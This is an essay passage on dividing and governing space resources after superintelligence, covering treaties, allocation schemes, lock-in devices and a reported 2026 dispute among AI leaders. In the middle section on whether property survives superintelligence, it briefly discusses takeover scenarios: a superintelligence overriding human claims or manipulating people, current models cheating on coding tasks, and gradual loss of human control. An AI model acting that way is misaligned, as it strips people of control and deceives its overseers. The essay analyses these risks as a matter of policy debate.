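The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further by declaring the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system the "common heritage of mankind". Its parties promised to set up an international system for sharing the resources once mining was about to become feasible. Only 17 countries have belonged to it since Saudi Arabia left in 2024. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and the Tony Blair Institute's *blockchain space governance* reports that people generally consider the agreement a failure for reasons like this.

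In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell whatever they extract from asteroids and other celestial bodies, while disclaiming any sovereignty over the bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. The comparison is reasonable for a few tonnes of ore, but under the same rule a company could turn all of Mercury into solar collectors and own them without claiming the planet.

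The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, support the American reading of the treaty. More than 60 countries have signed, though not Russia or China. The accords also provide for temporary "safety zones" around operations in space, where other operators should give notice and coordinate. The operators of a Dyson swarm, which would need traffic control to prevent collisions that could destroy it, could ask for a safety zone that surrounds the Sun.

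A United Nations working group is drafting recommended principles for space resources under a plan that runs to 2027. Its parent committee works by consensus, so any member can block the principles. Even if adopted, they would not be binding.

Some scholars want stronger common rules. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, compares two models and tends to favour the one based on the rules for deep-sea mining. Under those rules, some applicants must offer a site large enough for two mines, and an international authority reserves half of it for itself or for developing countries. But the United States never joined the convention that set up the rules, and in 2025 it moved to license mining of the international seabed under its own law.

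The other model, which the philosopher James Schwartz proposed, would give mining rights to states, much as the International Telecommunication Union coordinates satellite orbits and radio frequencies. But a right that belongs to a whole country can still enrich very few of its people. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, used the Union's system to file for 16 orbital positions. It kept several and rented them out through a company in which the king's daughter held a majority stake.

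None of these rules divides the Sun's light. The Outer Space Treaty opens space to every country and requires each to show "due regard" for the others, but it doesn't limit how much light one operator may block. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) points out that there isn't even a global system for managing satellite traffic. The treaty formally applies at other stars too, while the Moon Agreement covers only the solar system. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving a year's notice, which is short compared with a voyage lasting centuries.

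### Rules for a first allocation

If the major powers agreed to settle ownership before anyone left, they would need a rule for dividing the stars.

| Rule | Who gains most | What it makes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Whoever launches earliest and travels fastest | The order of arrival |
| Auction | Whoever is rich on the day of the sale | The distribution of wealth on that day |
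| Equal shares | People on the list, especially poor ones | The list of who counted |
| Common ownership with a dividend | Everyone who qualifies for payments | The body that manages the property |
| Staged release | People who come later | Only the rounds already held |

First come, first served needs the least agreement, but it encourages the wasteful race that Hanson described. It also rewards cheating. When the American government opened part of Oklahoma to settlers in 1889, thousands waited at the boundary for the signal, while others sneaked in early and took some of the best plots.

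An auction would avoid the race by giving each galaxy to the highest bidder. The world's assets were worth roughly $500 trillion in early 2026. If buyers spent all of that on the 20 billion galaxies within reach, the average price would be $25,000. If they spent 1 per cent of it, the average price would be $250, and someone with a trillion dollars could afford a fifth of the galaxies. Elon Musk became the first dollar trillionaire when SpaceX went public in June 2026, according to Phenomenal World. Rival bidders would push the price up, but the winners would still be the people who happened to be rich at the time. Sharing the proceeds equally would help everyone else, though they would receive a single payment for something that lasts billions of years.

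Equal shares would give each of the 8.2 billion people now alive about 2.4 galaxies. If owners could sell, the galaxies might end up with the same buyers as in an auction, but the original owners would receive the money. Something similar happened in the 1980s, when the American government gave out some mobile phone licences by lottery. A group of dentists won the one for Cape Cod and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million.

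Under common ownership, nobody has a share to sell. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half because the state was short of money, and residents could do little except vote. A dividend from the stars would likewise depend on whoever managed them, and the recipients might have no other income.

### The AI 2040 proposal

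The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) includes a proposal that combines several of these rules. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give this plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

The scenario covers the division of the cosmos only in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the team moved this material out of the main text because they worried that galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

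In the epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and can trade them for assets on Earth. Some sell, and the rich buy up their galaxies, so the distribution of wealth from before AGI carries over into permanent ownership of the cosmos. The epilogue treats this as a tolerable drawback, because even the poorest would be rich by the standards of 2026. Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, would apply in every region, whoever owned it, and the supplement suggests using AI nightwatchmen to enforce property rights. The epilogue also describes a plan to give a tenth of all resources to people who had behaved altruistically.

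The supplement discusses ways to slow the concentration of ownership. One is to make people wait before they can sell, though the supplement calls this somewhat paternalistic. Another is to distribute the resources in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium, and so on.

The case for tradable claims is that many people have no use for a galaxy and would rather have something they can enjoy. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander plays down the harm of a few oligarchs taking everything. He jokes that an ordinary person's worst case would be a terraformed moon in a galaxy belonging to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth.

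The rich might also be unable to buy many shares. All the world's investable assets, about $260 trillion in early 2026, would cover a price of only about $32,000 for each person's share. In the scenario, every citizen receives a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, so few would need to sell at that price. However, the fortunes of the rich would grow during the same boom, so how much they could buy would depend on how unequal wealth still was when sales began.

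### Shares that nobody can sell

One critic of the epilogue would be grateful for the future it describes but rejects its permanent inequality. If more resources mean longer lives, the critic argues, someone who sells a galaxy is selling years of life. The critic would therefore ban such sales, as many countries ban the sale of organs. The ban would also cover disguised sales, such as thousand-year leases and loans secured by a galaxy.

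The critic compares the epilogue's design with voucher privatisation in Russia. In 1992 the government began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. According to the critic, most people sold cheaply and a few owners gained control within a decade.

Economic research supports much of this. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who advised on the programme, calculated from voucher auction prices that all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion, about as much as the American cereal company Kellogg. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky later found that 22 business groups controlled around 40 per cent of the industry they surveyed in 2003.

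But the sale of vouchers was only one cause. Many people exchanged their vouchers for shares in their own workplaces, and managers later gained control of those shares. In 1995 and 1996 the government also let well-connected banks take stakes in some of the largest oil and metal companies through auctions that had little real competition and did not involve vouchers. Russians were also selling in desperate conditions, after prices had risen about 26-fold in a year. Nobody in the epilogue would need to sell a galaxy to buy food, but they might still sell too cheaply, because an unvisited galaxy is even harder to value than a Soviet factory.

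The Czech version is a more useful test of the critic's remedy. Czechs could not sell their vouchers, but they could hand them to investment funds, which collected about 70 per cent of them in the first round. Some fund managers then stripped the companies of their assets, a practice known as tunnelling. A ban on selling galaxies would therefore need to cover their management as well. Most people would need a manager, probably an AI system, for property they could never visit, and whoever controlled that system could get most of the benefits of ownership.

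### Keeping later rounds open

The critic also suggests dividing only the stars within 1,000 light years at first. Each later shell, another 1,000 light years deep, would go to people through some future competition or civic process. The first region contains roughly ten million stars, or about one for every 800 people alive today. It is a negligible part of the reachable universe, so a badly unfair first round would leave nearly everything still to divide. People would also have plenty of time to think, because a ship travelling at half the speed of light would take 2,000 years to reach the second shell.

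The supplement's version would release a tenth at each stage, but if each date were ten times later than the last, the final tenth would become available only after ten billion years. By then, cosmic expansion would have put beyond reach about four-fifths of the galaxies that are reachable now. Someone could send machines ahead to hold those galaxies unused, but the machines would have to obey whatever body ran the later rounds and keep everyone else out until those rounds took place.

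Owners from the first round might also refuse to let later rounds go ahead fairly. They would have more energy, more ships and bases nearer the frontier. Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, is an encouraging precedent, and *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* uses it to argue for institutions that expire unless their members renew them. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States about 61 per cent of the votes. Permanent agreements replaced them in 1973 and capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. The United States gave up its majority, but it still needed other countries as customers and partners, whereas the owner of a self-sufficient star system might not need anyone.

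### Copies and closed societies

Repeated rounds also reward people for multiplying. If every mind counts equally, one person's copies, doubling each year, would outnumber today's world population after 33 years. The organisers could treat all copies of one person as a single claimant, but copies that had lived apart for a thousand years might have no more in common than distant cousins. The organisers could instead draw up a list of claimants once and let copies and children split the original share. Nobody would then gain by copying themselves, but people born into large families would inherit very little.

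Newly designed minds are a harder case. If they were entitled to shares, a rich person could create millions of loyal ones and collect their shares. If they weren't, they would become a permanent class without property, perhaps the largest class. The critic says that deliberately making minds loyal to oneself might breach the epilogue's universal rights, but inspectors would have to distinguish doing so from an ordinary upbringing.

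Another objection is that some owners would be fanatics or tyrants. If shares went to governments, a dictatorship that had signed the agreement could rule its region forever, and other countries would be bound to respect its claim. If shares went to individuals, some people would found closed religious or political communities. Defenders answer that bans on slavery and torture, perhaps with a right to leave, would prevent the worst abuses. They add that religious toleration has worked better than fighting over whose beliefs should win, and that few communities keep exactly the same doctrine for more than a few centuries.

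This is a good defence when the alternative is a war over values. It is weaker on permanence, because believers could use AI to keep themselves and their children faithful. A right to leave also requires somewhere to go. Once every star has an owner, people who want to leave must find another owner willing to take them in, unless the agreement sets some territory aside for them.

### The scramble beforehand

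The supplement warns that if people think bargaining power will decide their share of a final division, they will spend the years before superintelligence competing for advantage when they should be cooperating to reduce its dangers. The critic replies that the epilogue creates the same incentive, because it would turn wealth on Earth into ownership of galaxies. An investor who believed the epilogue might oppose any safety measure that delayed a payout.

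The share for altruists works in the opposite direction, but it might mostly reward people who were good at looking altruistic. A tenth of the reachable universe is 2 billion galaxies. If a million people qualified, each would receive 2,000 galaxies, about 900 times as many as an ordinary person would get if the rest were divided equally. Whoever judged the applications would have enormous power, and candidates would have a strong incentive to study the judges.

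It is unclear how much this affects behaviour today. Few people make decisions with galaxies in mind, although Alexander describes well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry about ending up in a "permanent underclass". An early promise of equal shares that could not be sold might calm that fear, but only if people believed the promise.

### Would today's property survive?

In *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), Simon Lermen argues that nobody should expect human property claims to survive a superintelligence, because property lasts only as long as someone with enough power upholds it. The Aztecs' wealth did not protect them from the Spanish, who had the power to take their gold. A superintelligence would be far more powerful than any government, and Lermen sees no reason for it to hand the universe to its less capable creators. Even if it respected contracts, it could probably persuade people to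 sign everything away. Several superintelligences might respect one another's property, but humans would not be parties to their agreements.

Lermen adds that a superintelligence that cared about people would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. Shareholders who expect to receive galaxies are therefore relying on an AI that is obedient enough to protect their claims and indifferent to whether those claims are fair.

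Alexander replied that this middle case is quite possible. He agrees that if AI systems have goals of their own, nobody will get anything. But companies now train their systems to follow a written specification that requires them to serve users well and obey the law, and he doubts there will be time to replace this approach before superintelligence arrives. A chief executive who wanted the system to obey him alone would need help from his own safety researchers, and would risk prison if any of them talked. If the systems stay law-abiding, governments and companies will ask them for advice, and the new order will develop from the current one, with money and property still in place.

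Lermen answers that rules written for chatbots may not hold for a system with the power to take over, and other readers point out that current models still cheat on programming tasks. Another reader asks what would stop a whole company, rather than its chief executive, from serving itself. Its leaders might divide the universe among themselves and build machines to enforce the split. That would be a kind of property, but it need not be related to who owns shares today.

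Alexander's reply shows that present property could survive, which is all he claims, but not that it is likely to. *dos capital* lists the conditions for wise investors to end up owning galaxies. Among other things, people must remain the main owners of capital and keep making sensible decisions in a world of far more capable minds, governments must never redistribute much, and everyone must respect private property indefinitely, at any scale. Each of these conditions could fail, and would have many chances to over a long future.

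Lermen's argument applies to equal shares as much as to billionaires' holdings, since both need a power willing to protect them. A division might also matter a great deal even if it does not survive intact. The essay *carving up the future* describes how Spain and Portugal agreed in 1494, only 15 months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. They had no proper maps and did not know that he had reached a new continent. France, England and the Netherlands later ignored the line, and Portuguese settlers pushed far beyond it, yet Brazilians still speak Portuguese. The rival countries could overturn the agreement because they had ships and could win land from its owners. If stars prove easy to defend, latecomers will not be able to take them, and any correction will depend on the owners' consent or on machines that have, from the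 start, enforced the right to revise the division.

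## Should anything be locked in on purpose?

A permanent right to revise the division of the stars would itself be a form of lock-in. The same problem affects any freedom people want to keep. If later rulers can abolish it, it may not last, but if nobody can ever change it, its founders' mistakes may last too. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill called this the lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions to stop someone from locking in far more.

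The constitution of Germany's Weimar Republic had too little protection from amendment. In March 1933, with communist deputies in jail or in hiding and Nazi stormtroopers in the hall, parliament used the normal amendment procedure to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The United States nearly made the opposite mistake. In March 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving it the power to abolish slavery in the states. Only a few states had ratified it when the Civil War made it irrelevant.

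### The case for a strong authority

In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Physicists learned that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to build one.

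Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

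Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which is over 8,000 people in a world of 8.2 billion. If each could destroy a city and police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, about eight cities would still be destroyed. He therefore argues that general protection would require preventive policing, which catches plotters before they act. In his illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI passes anything suspicious to human officers. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

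Policing at home would not stop two governments from attacking each other if each gained by striking first, and a single country that refused to watch its citizens could endanger everyone. Bostrom concludes that the world would also need a global authority able to compel states. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

A black ball might be hard to recognise in advance. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers most fires. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to make a hot enough spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example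 shows why a safe past is weak evidence that untried inventions are safe.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technology will keep developing. But if destruction became easy enough, a few people could cause a catastrophe. Stopping technological development everywhere would also require an authority much like the one Bostrom describes.

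The greater difficulty, as Bostrom acknowledges, is that this authority could become a tyranny. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the government might never allow an experiment that showed a better way. He also accepts that even an unused surveillance system creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He still sees a case for building one early, since a black ball might leave only hours or days to respond. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

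His definitions make the trade less attractive. "Devastation" includes any event that kills 15 per cent of the world's population, or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. That would be horrific, but the survivors could rebuild, whereas people might never escape a tyranny run by loyal machines. The authority also couldn't safely step down until the dangerous knowledge was lost or someone had a defence against it. For anyone who cares about the very long run, a permanent authority makes sense only against dangers that are also permanent, or that would recur until nothing was left.

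Nielsen dislikes the freedom tags but asks whether someone could design surveillance with very strong guarantees of liberty. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet does much less harm. But Apple cannot arrest anyone, and it faces courts and competitors, which a world authority might not.

### Putting off the final choices

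Ord and MacAskill suggest that humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies or redesigning human nature. During this period, which they call the long reflection, people would go on with ordinary life while they debated what a good future would look like.

Antarctica is a small precedent. Seven countries claim parts of it, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 neither accepts nor rejects their claims. A later agreement bans mining there, and the rules for changing that ban become somewhat looser in 2048. The arrangement has kept the peace for more than sixty years. It has also been easy to obey, because mining under the ice would cost more than it earned. A similar ban on exploiting a star would be harder to obey, because the star would be worth more than it cost to exploit.

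Somebody would have to enforce the pause, since one group with a working swarm and a few probes could end it for everyone. The enforcer would have to decide what counted as reflection. It might have to rule on whether parents who used gene editing to make their children calmer were using medicine or altering human nature, and whether a campaign to end the pause was part of the debate or an attack on it. An enforcer that wanted to keep its power could keep extending the pause by claiming that humanity needed more time. Robin Hanson, who has called the long reflection a crazy bad idea, objects to the central control it would need.

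### What does waiting cost?

Bostrom estimated the price of delay in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies contains 10¹³ stars, that computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds.

If each person lived for a century, every century of delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives. Even with only ten billion biological people around each star, the loss would be tens of trillions of lives a second.

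Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any delay that people could realistically cause would waste only a tiny share of the total, while an existential catastrophe would waste nearly all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's later figures for the galaxies lost to cosmic expansion would justify a delay of about 50 million years.

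That conclusion depends on giving full weight to people who do not yet exist. Around 60 million people die every year, and some of them might have lived much longer with the medicine of a more advanced civilisation. Bostrom acknowledged that someone who cares only about people already alive has much more reason to hurry.

The pause could also fail. Suppose it carried a risk of permanent disaster of one in 1,000 per century, from war, accident or a coup by its enforcers. Over 10,000 years the total risk would be

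1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

Cosmic expansion would put about 0.0002 per cent of reachable galaxies out of reach over the same period. The danger of the pause itself would therefore matter nearly 50,000 times more than the lost galaxies, and the reflection would have to improve humanity's prospects by about a tenth to be worth it. A pause of a century or two would be much easier to justify.

### Weaker forms of protection

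Constitutions can protect something in several ways without giving all power to one body. The most direct is an entrenched clause, which lawmakers can change only with great difficulty or not at all. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic principles of human dignity, democracy and federalism, but its last article allows the German people to adopt a new constitution.

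Entrenchment can preserve an arrangement long after conditions have changed. The American constitution gives every state two senators and bars taking away a state's equal vote without its consent. In 1790 Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, whereas California now has more than 60 times as many as Wyoming.

Strong wording also doesn't guarantee that a rule will be enforced. The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one term and barred anyone from amending the limit. In 2015 the country's supreme court set the limit aside, and the sitting president won a second term two years later. An entrenched clause therefore gives a great deal of power to the people who interpret it. Such a clause probably does the least harm when it protects people's ability to change other things, for example by guaranteeing free elections.

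A sunset clause makes a power expire unless someone renews it. Since 1689 the English, and later British, army has needed Parliament's regular consent to exist in peacetime, which makes it harder for a ruler to govern by force. But renewal can become a formality. When the United States expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, Congress put an expiry date on 16 provisions, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Hitler's power to make laws was also due to expire after four years, but by then his party controlled parliament, which renewed it twice. In 1943 he extended it himself.

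Separation of powers requires several bodies to agree before anyone can act. Bostrom suggests designing a surveillance system to work only with the permission of several independent parties. Suppose there are five, each with a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. If all five must agree, corrupt parties have a one in 100,000 chance of being able to misuse the system. But if each party also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in an emergency, there is a 41 per cent chance that the system will be blocked when it is needed. If the agreement of any three is enough, each risk is a little under 1 per cent. These figures assume that nobody can bribe or threaten several parties at once.

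Exit rights let people leave a government they cannot change. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and the new wave of departures helped bring down the East German regime. Exit is a powerful check on governments, which is why bad ones try to prevent it. But exit rights also conflict with Bostrom's argument, because no government could stop someone beyond its reach from building a black ball.

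People with different values can also bargain. In a 2015 paper on "moral trade", Ord gave the example of one person who agrees to stop eating meat if another gives money to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better. Similarly, people who wanted to leave the Milky Way untouched might agree to let others fill the remaining 20 billion reachable galaxies with happy minds. The second group would give up almost nothing. Such bargains work badly when both sides want the same thing, or when one can gain by threatening to do what the other hates.

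| Device | What it can prevent | Who can abuse it | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong world authority | Mass destruction, wars between states | Whoever controls it | Perhaps never, if the danger remains |
| Long reflection | Hasty permanent choices | Whoever enforces the pause | Only if the enforcer lets it end |
| Entrenched clause | Legal repeal of basic rights | Its founders and interpreters | With great difficulty |
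| Sunset clause | Temporary powers becoming permanent | Whoever controls the renewal vote | Yes, by refusing to renew it |
| Separation of powers | Seizure of power by one group | Groups that collude or block everything | Yes, if enough bodies agree |
| Exit rights | Trapping people under a bad government | People escaping justified rules | Yes, and rulers can do so too easily |
| Bargain between values | Fights over whose values win | People who make threats | Yes, while both sides need the deal |

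No device in the table passes all three tests. The authority that could stop the worst disasters is the hardest to remove. The devices that are easy to reverse depend on officials still needing other people's votes, money or cooperation.

### From satellites to a world government

The satellite network Intelsat, which began under interim agreements in 1964, shows how a temporary arrangement can work. The American company Comsat managed the system and cast the votes of the United States, which held a majority. Comsat could block any important decision, but to pass one it also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. The agreements required a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, with the goal of having them in force by the start of 1970.

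Members did not settle the permanent agreements until 1971, and these took effect only in 1973, three years after the target. The 1964 agreements kept the interim rules in force until a replacement was ready. A deadline of this kind forces members to talk, but whoever benefits from the temporary rules can wait without losing that benefit. A true sunset clause would have put more pressure on Comsat, but it could have left a working satellite network with no legal basis.

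Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) cites Intelsat as a model for governing the first project to build AGI. That project would decide whose instructions the AGI followed. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm every rival and become a world government without anyone having planned it. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and holds its recommendations only weakly. Forethought prefers a project run by several democratic governments, under a temporary agreement that they would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. By then, advanced AI could help them think about permanent arrangements.

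The note also recommends giving each country a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries don't have far more power per person. Fixed shares matter because digital minds could multiply quickly. If two countries started with equal populations and one doubled its population every year, after ten years it would have over 99.9 per cent of the votes under one person, one vote. With fixed shares it would still have half, but each of its citizens would have about a thousandth of the voting power of a citizen in the other country. Forethought recognises this tension but does not resolve it.

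Leaving out most of the world is harder to defend. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people multiplies representation by 100 million, while including everyone would multiply it by only about another ten. It also cites a survey in which 64 per cent of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. But billions of people would have no vote in a body that might govern them forever. Forethought proposes giving them major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, but the members could later withdraw both unless outsiders could enforce them.

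A government with superintelligence might also need partners far less than Comsat did. A promise to renegotiate would then be worth little unless the AI systems were built to stop obeying the interim government when its term ended.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand governing decisions to superintelligent AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if curing cancer meant having to "lose all agency and control and voice in the future", that was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

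Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said of decisions where lives are at stake that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

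Amodei answered in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that autocracy would be wrong even if it made better decisions than democracy, and that the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he sees both benefits and dangers in letting AI work alone. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

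In their public statements, the executives therefore agree that AI should not govern. But people could lose control without ever deciding to give it up, as Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay written in his own name. He imagines a company whose AI makes better decisions than its managers, so human involvement only slows it down. Competition then pushes the managers to step aside, and the same thing happens across the economy and, increasingly, in government. Banning government by AI would not prevent this, because no single step would count as a handover, while banning all delegation would prevent it but also give up the cancer drugs.

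On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a compromise in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but only after showing that they had enough safeguards for the next step. This resembles a sunset clause more than an entrenched one, because development stops by default until someone justifies continuing. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Whoever checked compliance would need the power to refuse the next step, and would have to use it before the systems became too capable to stop.
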